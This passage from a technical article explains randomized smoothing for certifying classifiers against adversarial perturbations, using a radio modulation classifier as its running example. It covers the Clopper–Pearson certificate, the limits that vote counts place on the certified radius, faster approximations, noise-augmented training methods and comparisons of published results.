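Kim and colleagues applied the same kind of test to their 20 votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that PREDICT returns a class other than $g(x)$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs. With $\alpha=0.001$ and only two classes receiving votes, the leading class needs 67 votes out of 100, 553 out of 1,000 or about 5,165 out of 10,000, so PREDICT can decide closer contests when it has more votes. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, with $\sigma=0.25$, PREDICT abstained on 12 per cent of images at 100 votes, 4 per cent at 1,000 and 1 per cent at 10,000. A prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds.

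### CERTIFY uses two separate samples

CERTIFY first draws a small sample of votes, 100 in the original experiments, and uses it only to guess the top class. It then draws a second, independent sample of $n$ votes and counts the number $k$ that go to the guessed class. From this count it calculates a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$, the probability at which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$:

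$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,\underline{p_A}^{\,i}\,(1-\underline{p_A})^{n-i}=\alpha .$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and most software computes it as the $\alpha$-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, CERTIFY returns the guessed class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$; otherwise it abstains. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on fingerprints for recognising copied images, uses the same two samples and the same bound, so the procedure has changed little since 2019.

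Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 votes for a radio window go to QPSK, with $\sigma=0.05$. At $\alpha=0.001$ the lower bound on the QPSK probability is 0.890, so the certified radius is $0.05\times1.23=0.061$. Using the raw share of 0.9 would have given 0.064.

Choosing the class from a separate first sample prevents a selection error. Suppose the base classifier is exactly split between two classes, so that any positive radius is false. For a class chosen in advance, the bound rises above one half with probability at most $\alpha$. If the engineer instead chooses the leading class from the same sample used to compute the bound, either class can produce a false certificate, and the probability can reach $2\alpha$. PREDICT avoids this error with one sample because its two-sided test allows for a lead by either class.

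The first sample can be small because CERTIFY will nearly always abstain if the guess is wrong. A class that is not the most frequent has a true probability of at most one half, so the lower bound computed from the second sample will exceed one half with probability at most $\alpha$.

The failure probability $\alpha$ covers only the random draw of noise. If an engineer ran CERTIFY many times on one window with $\alpha=0.001$, at most about one run in a thousand would return a class or radius that is false for the smoothed classifier. $\alpha$ is not the probability that an attack succeeds, or that the label is wrong, since a smoothed classifier can consistently predict the wrong class.

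### The number of votes limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote does not show that $p_A=1$. If the true probability is $p$, all $n$ votes agree with probability $p^n$. Setting $p^n=\alpha$ gives the lower bound $\alpha^{1/n}$, and so

$$R\le\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

This ceiling applies even to a classifier that returns the same class everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. The table compares the ceiling with the radius when 90 per cent of the votes agree.

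| Votes $n$ | $\alpha$ | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 90 per cent agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | $1.08\sigma$ | $0.58\sigma$ |
| 100 | 0.001 | $1.50\sigma$ | $0.76\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | $2.46\sigma$ | $1.11\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | $3.20\sigma$ | $1.23\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | $3.81\sigma$ | $1.26\sigma$ |

With unlimited votes, the last column would reach $1.28\sigma$, so sampling beyond 10,000 votes helps mainly with windows on which the base classifier is almost unanimous. An engineer can also calculate the minimum number of votes from the radius the application requires. At $\alpha=0.001$, a radius of $\sigma$ takes at least 40 votes, $2\sigma$ takes 301, $3\sigma$ about 5,100 and $4\sigma$ about 218,000.

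Most published graphs of certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius grows, then drop suddenly to zero because of this ceiling. The drop comes from the statistical estimate, not the classifier. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) traces it to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is too cautious when $p_A$ is close to 1. The paper's remedy is to draw one extra random number $W$ between 0 and 1 and use it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds, so that the failure probability is exactly $\alpha$. After a unanimous vote, the new bound is $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$. The gain is usually small. With 100,000 votes and $W=0.5$, the radius rises from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.84\sigma$.

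### Running time and the load on a receiver

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image, using 100,000 votes on a single graphics card. They certified only 500 ImageNet images. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RRISE* that the full set of 50,000 would have taken more than 1,500 hours at that speed. Certification is still slow on newer hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds for an ImageNet image on A100 cards, the latter with a different network.

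A radio receiver has far less time. At one million samples a second, windows of 128 samples arrive 7,812 times a second. To take 10,000 votes on each window, the receiver must run the network 78 million times a second. That is nearly 12,000 times the rate in the 2019 timing for CIFAR-10, which amounts to about 6,700 runs a second, although a radio window has only a twelfth as many input numbers as a CIFAR-10 image.

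An engineer would therefore normally run CERTIFY offline, on recorded windows. Certifying 10,000 held-out windows with 10,000 votes each takes 100 million runs, as many as certifying 1.3 seconds of the live stream. The live receiver can run PREDICT with fewer votes, but even 100 votes per window takes 781,000 runs a second, so a receiver with modest hardware may have to classify only some windows.

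The offline certificates describe how robust the smoothed classifier is on windows like those in the test set, but they give no radius for a new window. To get one, the receiver has to run CERTIFY on that window. The certified ball is centred on the signal as received, including anything an attacker has already added. If the attacker's perturbation is shorter than the radius, the original window also lies inside the ball, and the smoothed classifier gives it the same class.

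### Failure probabilities over many windows

A receiver that certified every window at $\alpha=0.001$ could issue up to 7.8 false certificates a second on average, or about 28,000 an hour. A false certificate usually overstates the radius only slightly.

The engineer can divide $\alpha$ by the number of windows, 28 million, to keep the probability of even one false certificate below 0.001 for the whole hour rather than for each window. At 10,000 votes, this lowers the ceiling on the radius modestly, from $3.20\sigma$ to $2.82\sigma$.

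The correction matters less for a test set. Among 1,000 certified windows, the expected number of false certificates is at most one, which overstates certified accuracy by no more than about 0.1 percentage points on average. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy, and they found the difference negligible when $\alpha$ is small. The choice of test inputs adds a larger error. With 500 images and a certified accuracy of 49 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is more than four percentage points either way.

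### How an attacker can force abstention

The radius from CERTIFY applies to $g$, the result of a vote over unlimited copies. A deployed receiver runs PREDICT with a limited number of copies. Inside the certified radius, an attacker cannot make PREDICT return a wrong class with probability above $\alpha$, but can push the vote close enough to a tie that PREDICT abstains on most attempts. When PREDICT abstains, a spectrum monitor fails to identify the transmission.

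Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a margin. The bound on the vote from the proof in the previous section makes this easy for two classes. The leading class keeps a share of at least $s$ as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2\le R-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(s).$$

At $\alpha=0.001$, PREDICT abstains about one time in a thousand if the top class has a share of roughly 0.80 with 100 votes, 0.60 with 1,000 or 0.53 with 10,000. Requiring these shares reduces the radius by $0.84\sigma$, $0.25\sigma$ and $0.08\sigma$ respectively. The QPSK window has a certified radius of $1.23\sigma$, so if the receiver takes 100 votes, an attacker may be able to force abstention with a perturbation longer than $0.39\sigma$. With 1,000 votes, this threshold rises to $0.98\sigma$.

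### Fewer votes with the same kind of guarantee

The simplest way to use fewer votes is to accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer votes commonly reduced the radius by only about 20 per cent at the same confidence. In the table above, for example, going from 100,000 votes to 1,000 at 90 per cent agreement lowers the radius by 12 per cent. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends that analysis, using a normal approximation to predict the reduction in radius for a given number of votes. This approximation is useful for choosing $n$ in advance, but the certificate should still use the exact bound.

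An engineer who only wants to know whether a window is robust at one fixed radius can save even more votes, because many windows are clear cases. Voráček calculated that if the true probability is 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4, 1,000 votes give the wrong answer about twice in a billion attempts. In such a case, the other 99,000 votes in a budget of 100,000 are unnecessary.

Testing repeatedly in order to stop early can raise the probability of a false certificate above $\alpha$. An engineer who tests at 1,000 votes, fails, and tests again at 10,000 has two chances of a false certificate, and the first test alone already allows an error probability of $\alpha$. Voráček replaces the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain $p_A$ simultaneously with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The engineer can then check the result after any vote and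 stop when it is clear.

One version updates the interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, $2^k$, and allots a failure probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ to that update. These amounts never total more than $\alpha$, however long the sampling lasts. The other version places imaginary bets against every possible value of $p_A$ and rules out a value if the bets against it ever multiply the starting stake by $1/\alpha$. Bets against the true value are fair, so the probability of ruling it out is at most $\alpha$.

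On CIFAR-10, the betting version needed on average 531 votes to decide a radius of 0.5 and about 2,150 for radii of 1.25 and 2. An earlier method, which splits $\alpha$ equally among a few fixed sample sizes, needed between 1,976 and 4,623 votes. The only drawback is that the engineer doesn't learn the exact radius, because sampling stops once the chosen one is decided. At 531 votes per window, the radio receiver would still have to run the classifier 4.1 million times a second.

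*Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (Franco, Kempkes and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that reduces the number of samples to roughly its square root. However, the method needs a quantum computer and certifies against bit flips in an encoded input rather than perturbations within an ℓ2 ball.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing estimates the vote without taking it

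Lin and colleagues avoid running the network on noisy copies altogether. Their method replaces the votes with a calculation:

1. Run the network once on the clean input, and compute how each feature in its last hidden layer changes with each input number.
2. Assume that the features change linearly with the noise, and treat the weights of the final layer as slightly uncertain. The class scores then have an approximately Gaussian distribution.
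3. Replace that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. A formula known as the Laplace bridge supplies its parameters.
4. Draw many lists from the Dirichlet distribution, which is cheap, and count how often the leading class has the largest probability.
5. Put this count through the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

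The method cut the time per image from 690.9 seconds to 1.4 on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, with a compact network called SqueezeNet, a speedup of 494 times. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, the speedups were 28 and 33 times. On A100 cards, a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8.

Lin and colleagues' proof does not support their description of the result as a certificate. The confidence bound in step 5 covers only the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution, so it would be just as tight if that distribution bore no relation to how the network votes. Their main theorem limits the error of step 3 when the spread of the scores is small, but the radius calculation ignores even that error. No result limits the error of step 2, which assumes small noise, but at $\sigma=0.5$ the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of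 28. The radius formula also does not apply to the approximated classifier, because the smoothing theorem requires one fixed base classifier and step 2 builds a new approximation at every input.

The paper's results show how far the estimate can be from the real vote. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary sampling certified the correct class on 8.4 per cent of images at radius zero and on none at radius 1. For Laplace-bridged smoothing, the paper reported 85.4 and 75.2 per cent. A radius of 1 is $2\sigma$, so the correct class must win at least 97.7 per cent of the votes, and a sample of 100,000 real votes would almost always detect such a lead. If both results are for the same network, as the set-up suggests, about three-quarters of the test images received a radius of at least 1 that the real votes do not support.

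Lin and colleagues present this gap as an advantage, because their method needs no training on noisy data. More plausibly, the linear approximation misses the damage that noise does to a network that wasn't trained on it. The method may still help rank inputs quickly by likely robustness, but an engineer would have to confirm any radius with real votes.

### Proxy certificates and learned radii

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives up less of the guarantee and states which part it gives up. Its proxy certificate accepts an input if the base classifier's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The engineer sets this threshold by running the full certificate on a few hundred clean, unlabelled inputs and choosing a value high enough that the proxy seldom accepts an input that the full certificate rejects.

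A correction extends this limit to attacked inputs. To allow false approvals on at most a share $\alpha$ of inputs under perturbations of length $r$, the threshold has to meet the stricter limit $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-r/\sigma)$ on noisy copies of the clean inputs. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.5$, that limit is 2.7 per cent at $r=0.14$, 0.4 per cent at $r=0.5$ and 0.08 per cent at $r=0.75$. Establishing the last figure would take at least 1,200 calibration inputs. The experiments used between 200 and 500, so the standard proxy certified nothing at that radius.

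On ImageNet at $r=0.14$, the proxy accepted 56.1 per cent of images, compared with 70.1 per cent for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 votes. Deciding whether to accept an image takes one network run and choosing its label takes another 50, so the proxy method uses 51 runs instead of 2,000, about 39 times fewer. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejected an input recovered the lost acceptances and was 2.4 times faster than smoothing alone.

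The guarantee is marginal: on average over future inputs, at most 5 per cent will be accepted even though an attacker has changed their label. At 7,812 windows a second, that would allow about 390 false approvals a second. The rate can be higher for a particular class, and an attacker who can choose which transmissions to disturb will target such a class. The guarantee also requires the clean inputs in service to come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, so a change in SNR or channel would require recalibration.

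Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from a single run on the clean input. They compare its predictions with real votes on a calibration set and subtract a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. The time saved makes up for the training time after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, which a radio receiver would process in 13 seconds or less. On CIFAR-10 the system certified 70.3 per cent of images at radius zero, compared with 70.9 per cent using 10,000 votes. Both methods used a confidence of only 75 per cent in these main comparisons.

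A more serious gap for security is that this guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, which attacked inputs are not. The system also returns the second network's answer instead of the vote, and an attacker can target that ordinary network directly. The radius is valid for $g$ around a clean input, but it does not apply to the network whose answer is returned.

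### Errors that invalidate a reported certificate

- **Using the raw vote share as $p_A$.** Twenty unanimous votes would then give an infinite radius, when the correct limit at $\alpha=0.05$ is $1.08\sigma$.
- **Choosing the class and bounding its probability with the same votes.** This can double the failure probability.
- **Repeating a failed test with more votes, or keeping the best of several runs.** Only a method that divides $\alpha$ among the attempts allows this.
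- **Trying several noise levels on each input and reporting the largest radius.** Each $\sigma$ defines a different smoothed classifier, and the theorem assumes that $\sigma$ does not change with the input.
- **Reusing noise that the attacker can predict.** An attacker who knows the random seed can design a perturbation against those particular noisy copies.
- **Certifying one classifier and deploying another.** A radius for the vote does not protect a receiver that runs the base classifier once per window.

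## How to train the classifier on noisy data

Even a correctly computed certificate is of little use if the base classifier's predictions vary across noisy copies of the same input, as they usually do when a network is trained only on clean data. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Its median accuracy across the ten classes was 91 per cent without smoothing, 15 per cent at $\sigma=0.12$ and zero at $\sigma=0.25$. When Cohen and colleagues trained their network on images with noise of $\sigma=0.25$, its smoothed version classified 77 per cent of test images correctly at that noise level.

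### Noisy inputs lie apart from clean ones

For the radio window, noise of $\sigma=0.05$ has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}=0.8$, and more than 99 per cent of noise vectors have lengths between 0.7 and 0.9, so almost no noisy copy is close to the original window. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the signal, so a noisy copy of a unit-energy window has a length of about $\sqrt{1+0.64}=1.28$. Every clean window has length 1, so the sets of clean and noisy windows hardly overlap.

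Cohen and colleagues made the same argument for photographs. Ordinary training includes no inputs from the noisy set, so it doesn't determine how the network labels them. The mismatch may be smaller for radio, because datasets such as RML2016.10a already include low-SNR windows. But adding noise of $\sigma=0.05$ lowers the SNR of the cleanest window to about 2 dB, and a training set made up mainly of strong signals will contain few windows like that.

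### The standard recipe

The usual remedy is noise augmentation, which Cohen and colleagues took over from Lecuyer and colleagues:

1. Choose the noise level $\sigma$ for the vote.
2. At each training step, take a batch of examples and add a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate.
3. Apply any fixed standardisation, such as subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, after adding the noise.
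4. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss against the correct labels, and update the network.
5. After training, run PREDICT and CERTIFY with the same $\sigma$.

Fresh noise matters because a network can memorise a fixed set of noisy copies. The order in step 3 keeps the certified radius in the units of the original input. If an engineer divides the input by 0.225 before adding the noise, a certified radius of 0.5 corresponds to 0.11 in the original units. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by making standardisation the first layer of the network.

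They also varied the training noise while keeping $\sigma=0.5$ in the vote. Of the levels they tried, certified accuracy was highest when the two matched, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

### The training loss is not the vote's loss

Cohen and colleagues justified the recipe in two steps. Ideally, training would maximise the log-probability that the base classifier returns the correct class $c_i$ on a noisy copy of each example $x_i$:

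$$\sum_i \log \mathbb{P}\big(f(x_i+\varepsilon)=c_i\big).$$

Gradient methods cannot work with this directly, because a label changes abruptly or not at all. The first step is therefore to replace the label with $F_{c_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)$, the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The second step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

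$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log F_{c_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\right]\le\log\mathbb{E}\left[F_{c_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\right].$$

The left-hand side is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on noisy examples, so reducing that loss raises a lower bound on an approximation to the ideal objective.

Mohapatra and colleagues objected that the two objectives remain different. The training procedure calculates a loss for each noisy copy and averages the losses, whereas the smoothed classifier averages the answers first and incurs a single loss on the result. (They call the training loss a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's loss, but by Jensen's inequality it is an upper bound.)

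A two-class example shows that the difference can matter. Suppose network A assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 on nine noisy copies out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth, while network B assigns it 0.6 on every copy. The average loss is 0.47 for A and 0.51 for B, so training favours A. But A classifies only 90 per cent of the copies correctly, which gives a certified radius of $1.28\sigma$, and B has a larger certified radius because it classifies every copy correctly.

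Training on more noisy copies of each example gives a more precise estimate of the training loss but does not change the objective. Mohapatra and colleagues compared one copy per example with 10, 25 and 50. At $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was 55 per cent with one copy, 68 per cent with 10 and 48 per cent with 50.

### When noisy training helps and when it hurts

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, report that noisy training does not help on every kind of data. They analysed two classes, 0 and 1, with noise of strength $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in the vote, and assumed that learning succeeds perfectly. The trained network then averages the true probability of class 1 over the training noise around each point, and returns class 1 if the average is at least one half. The smoothed classifier takes a vote of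 the network's outputs under noise of strength $\beta$.

They studied the excess risk, which is the smoothed classifier's error rate on clean inputs minus that of the best unsmoothed classifier. Noisy training is worthwhile if some $\alpha>0$ gives a lower excess risk than $\alpha=0$. Whether such an $\alpha$ exists depends on the interference distance, their term for the distance between separate regions of the input space that belong to class 1.

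**Large distances.** Suppose class 1 occupies several balls separated by gaps wider than the reach of either noise. Near the edge of a ball, much of the noise lands outside it, where the class is 0. Training with noise therefore shrinks each ball, and the vote shrinks it again. No other ball is near enough to make up the loss, so any training noise raises the error. Pal and Sulam also derived an upper bound on the excess risk for regions of any shape, which grows with both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This means that no benefit is guaranteed without further assumptions about the data, though it does not prove that the risk itself grows.

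**Small distances.** Their one-dimensional example has inputs spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Class 1 fills this interval except for a gap of width 0.04 in the middle. The vote uses noise spread evenly over a width of 0.93. Without noisy training, class 1 receives at most $0.46/0.93$, or 49.5 per cent, of the votes at any point, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 everywhere and is wrong on 92 per cent of inputs.

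We now add training noise with a width of 0.1. Inside the gap, 60 per cent of the noise lands in class 1, so the trained network labels the gap as class 1 too. Class 1 then gets at least half the votes everywhere, and the smoothed classifier is wrong only in the gap, on 8 per cent of inputs. If the gap were wider than 0.05, half the width of the training noise, the network would no longer label all of it as class 1 and the benefit would disappear.

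The error rates make this example look more encouraging than it is, because each smoothed classifier gives a single answer for every input. Noisy training only changes that answer from the rare class to the common one. The general theorem uses the same construction, so it proves that noisy training can help but does not explain how it produces a useful classifier.

The model of learning is also not quite right. The probability that a noisy input came from a particular clean input depends on the noise and on how common that clean input is. Pal and Sulam's formula leaves out how common the clean input is, so it is exact only where clean inputs are evenly spread. Photographs and radio signals are far from evenly spread in their input spaces.

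They first placed discs of radius 10 at random in a 100 × 100 square. Noisy training never helped when the minimum gap between discs was 3, but with smaller gaps it helped once the noise in the vote was strong enough. Their experiments on real data did not depend on the formula. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, varying both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. They tested 10,000 MNIST images with 100 noisy copies each and 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with 200 copies each. On both datasets, some training noise always reduced the error of the vote, and the best $\alpha$ was not always equal to $\beta$.

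Pal and Sulam infer that real images have small interference distances, but they did not measure those distances and say it is unclear how to do so efficiently. The results fit equally well with Cohen and colleagues' explanation that a network trained on clean images labels noisy ones poorly because it has never seen any. The theory cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it assumes the network has learned the right answer everywhere, even where it had no data.

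The finding about unequal noise levels is more useful in practice, and it need not conflict with Cohen and colleagues' advice to use equal levels. Pal and Sulam measured error on clean inputs, which corresponds to certified accuracy at radius zero, while Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy over a range of radii. The certificate depends only on the noise used in the vote, so an engineer can tune the training noise freely. A sensible procedure is to start with equal levels, try a few higher training levels, and choose the one with the best certified accuracy at the required radius on validation data.

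### Labels that the network can no longer fit

Unlike Pal and Sulam's ideal learner, real networks can represent only some functions. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) proved that above a critical noise level, noisy training rules out some labellings of the training set that the network could previously fit without error.

Three equally common training points on a line show how such a threshold arises. The middle point belongs to class A, and its two neighbours, each at distance $D$, belong to class B. With little noise, the best classifier labels all three correctly. Once $\sigma$ exceeds about $0.85D$, noisy copies of the two neighbours outnumber noisy copies of the middle point even at the middle point's position, so the best classifier for the noisy data labels that point B.

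Gao and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to this effect of noisy training, and their experiments with randomly labelled data support that explanation. As they added noise, accuracy fell on both clean and attacked inputs. Because the classifier could fit fewer labellings, training accuracy also moved closer to test accuracy, making it a better guide to accuracy on new data. They also found that noise augmentation alone gave some resistance to attacks, while smoothing without it was ineffective. The vote can also reduce accuracy, especially for particular classes.

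### Training for the vote

Several methods add something to noise augmentation so that the training objective better matches the smoothed classifier. None of them changes the certificate.

**Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier (SmoothAdv).** Salman and colleagues introduced this method in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Ordinary adversarial training attacks the network itself, but here the target is the average over noisy copies. For an example $x$ with correct class $y$, the algorithm draws $m$ noise vectors and uses projected gradient descent to look for the input within distance $r$ of $x$ that maximises

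$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_y(x'+\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The method then adds the same noise vectors to the attacked input $x'$ and trains the network on the resulting copies. Each copy goes through the network once per attack step and once more for training. With 4 copies and 10 attack steps, one update takes 44 passes instead of one. This method suits an engineer who has time for long training runs and is working with a modest network, and most radio classifiers are modest in size.

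**Direct maximisation of the radius (MACER).** Cohen and colleagues had suggested training the base classifier to maximise certified accuracy at a chosen radius. Zhai and colleagues (2020) developed a method close to this in *MACER*. They average the network's class probabilities over several noisy copies and put those averages, $\hat p_c$, into the radius formula in place of the vote shares:

$$\hat R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_y)-\Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{c\ne y}\hat p_c\Big)\right).$$

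Gradient descent can increase this estimate because it changes smoothly with the network's weights. One term of the loss penalises misclassification, and another penalises correctly classified examples whose estimated radius is below a target. The method does not run an attack during training, so it is faster than SmoothAdv when both use the same number of noisy copies.

The estimate $\hat R$ is only a training aid, so the engineer still has to run CERTIFY after training. Network B in the earlier example assigns the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, so $\hat R$ is just $0.25\sigma$ even though the vote is unanimous.

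**Consistency regularisation.** Jeong and Shin (2020) add a penalty when the network's predictions differ among noisy copies of the same input. If $F(x+\varepsilon)$ is the list of class probabilities for one copy and $\hat F(x)$ is the average over copies, the extra loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\varepsilon)\big)\right]+\eta\,H\big(\hat F(x)\big).$$

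The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one copy's probabilities are from the average. The entropy $H$ is high when the average spreads probability over several classes, so the second term favours confident predictions. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ control the balance between accuracy and robustness.

In the two-network example, the divergence averages 0.52 for network A and zero for network B. With $\lambda=1$ and no entropy term, the total loss becomes 0.99 for A and 0.51 for B, so the network with the unanimous vote now has the lower loss. The method needs at least two noisy copies of each example but no attack. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses it for part of its system because it was the fastest of the available training methods and still competitive. It is therefore a good first addition when plain noise augmentation gives radii that are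 too small.

### Putting a denoiser before the classifier

All these methods require training or retraining the classifier. Lin and colleagues count this requirement among the main limitations of randomized smoothing, because it prevents certifying an existing network without retraining it. Their Laplace-bridged smoothing is an attempt to avoid noisy training.

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, works with an existing classifier. It removes the noise from each copy before classification:

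$$f(x+\varepsilon)=f_{\text{clf}}\big(\text{denoise}(x+\varepsilon)\big).$$

The denoiser counts as part of the base classifier, as a fixed signal filter does, so the certificate remains valid. Poor denoising makes the votes inconsistent, which makes the certified radii small.

Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model is trained to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. It normally generates images from pure noise in many small steps, but smoothing needs only one step. The model takes inputs of the form $\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a$ depends on the step. To match this form, the engineer picks the step at which $(1-a)/a=\sigma^2$ and multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{a}$. If the images are on the scale used to train the model, $\sigma=0.5$ gives $a=0.8$ and a multiplier of 0.89.

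With this method and no retraining, Sun and colleagues measured 86.6 per cent accuracy at radius zero on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.25$, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 77 per cent. Some of this gain probably comes from a larger and newer classifier. At $\sigma=1$, the denoiser certified fewer images than plain noise augmentation had in 2019, both at radius 0.5 (32.2 against 34 per cent) and at radius 1.5 (10.3 against 14 per cent). On ImageNet, the denoiser did better than noise augmentation at both noise levels that Sun and colleagues tested. At $\sigma=0.5$, for example, it certified 52.4 per cent of images at radius 1, compared with 37 per cent.

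Carlini and colleagues also improved their results by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. This is again training on noisy data, except that the denoiser processes each noisy image before it reaches the classifier.

A denoiser is the natural choice when the engineer cannot retrain the classifier or already has a good generative model of the data. For radio, the denoiser may have to be trained first. Running time is also an obstacle. The CIFAR-10 system, which combines a 50-million-parameter denoiser with an 87-million-parameter classifier, took 14 seconds to produce 10,000 votes on an RTX 4090 graphics card. That is about 710 votes a second, or less than one vote for every ten windows the radio receives.

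### How the methods compare

No single comparison from 2025 or 2026 covers all these methods under the same conditions. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the best noise level at each radius. The results for SmoothAdv and MACER are earlier ones listed in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025). The others are Cohen and colleagues' results and Sun and colleagues' measurements of Carlini and colleagues' denoiser.

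| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| SmoothAdv | 54 | 41 | 32 |
| MACER | 59 | 46 | 38 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier not retrained | 57 | 38 | 29 |

The rows use different networks and numbers of votes, so small differences mean little. But SmoothAdv and MACER improve on plain noise augmentation by 9 to 16 percentage points at every radius, so the training method matters a lot even with the same certificate. MACER also certifies more images than the much larger denoising system, especially at radius 1.

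Sun and colleagues ran the strongest recent controlled comparison themselves. They addressed a limitation of all the methods above, which is that a single $\sigma$ cannot suit every input. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each input normally invalidates the certificate, but they proved that the certificate remains valid within any ball where the chosen $\sigma$ is constant. Their system therefore uses two smoothed classifiers. The first selects a noise level and certifies a radius within which that selection cannot change. The second classifies the input at the selected level and certifies a radius for its answer. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each part receives half of the failure probability $\alpha$.

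To train the first classifier, they used 100 votes to estimate each training image's radius at every candidate noise level, and taught the network to favour the levels with larger radii. They then fine-tuned the second classifier on images denoised at the selected levels. On CIFAR-10, the system certified 45.3 per cent of images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2 per cent for Multiscale, the best earlier method with several noise levels. At radius 0.75, it certified 34.2 per cent, up from 28.5 per cent for Multiscale. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image, about 60 per cent longer than ordinary smoothing.

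A fixed noise level is still usually the better choice for an engineer who needs only one radius. In the same paper, the unmodified classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ reached 57.0 per cent at radius 0.5, compared with 45.3 for the two-part system. On ImageNet, a fixed $\sigma=0.5$ did better at every reported radius up to 1.5, and $\sigma=1$ did better at radius 2. The two-part system is useful when one classifier has to give reasonable certificates at both small and large radii.

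Newer tables can misreport earlier results. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with several kinds of smoothing, but lists the original method's ImageNet results at half the correct radii. For $\sigma=0.25$, it gives 48.7 per cent at radius 0.25, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 49 per cent at radius 0.5. The new method's 55.6 per cent at radius 0.5 therefore looks almost 19 points better than the original, when the real difference is less than 7.

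## What smoothing costs in clean accuracy

A smoothed classifier must classify every input with noise added, so it usually makes more mistakes on clean inputs than a similar network without smoothing. Raising the noise level σ allows larger certified radii but hides more of the input. The training methods in the previous section reduce this loss of accuracy but do not eliminate it.

### Accuracy and radius on ImageNet

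Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each noise level. Clean accuracy was 67 per cent at σ = 0.25, 57 per cent at 0.50 and 44 per cent at 1.00. The lowest level is the natural choice for small radii, but it cannot give large ones. With 100,000 votes the ceiling is $3.81\sigma$, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Certifying a radius of 1 therefore took twice the noise, at a cost of ten points of clean accuracy. (Their summary table also gives σ = 0.50 as the best level for a radius of 2, with 19 per cent certified. The ceiling at that level is 1.91, so the entry probably belongs to σ = 1.00.)

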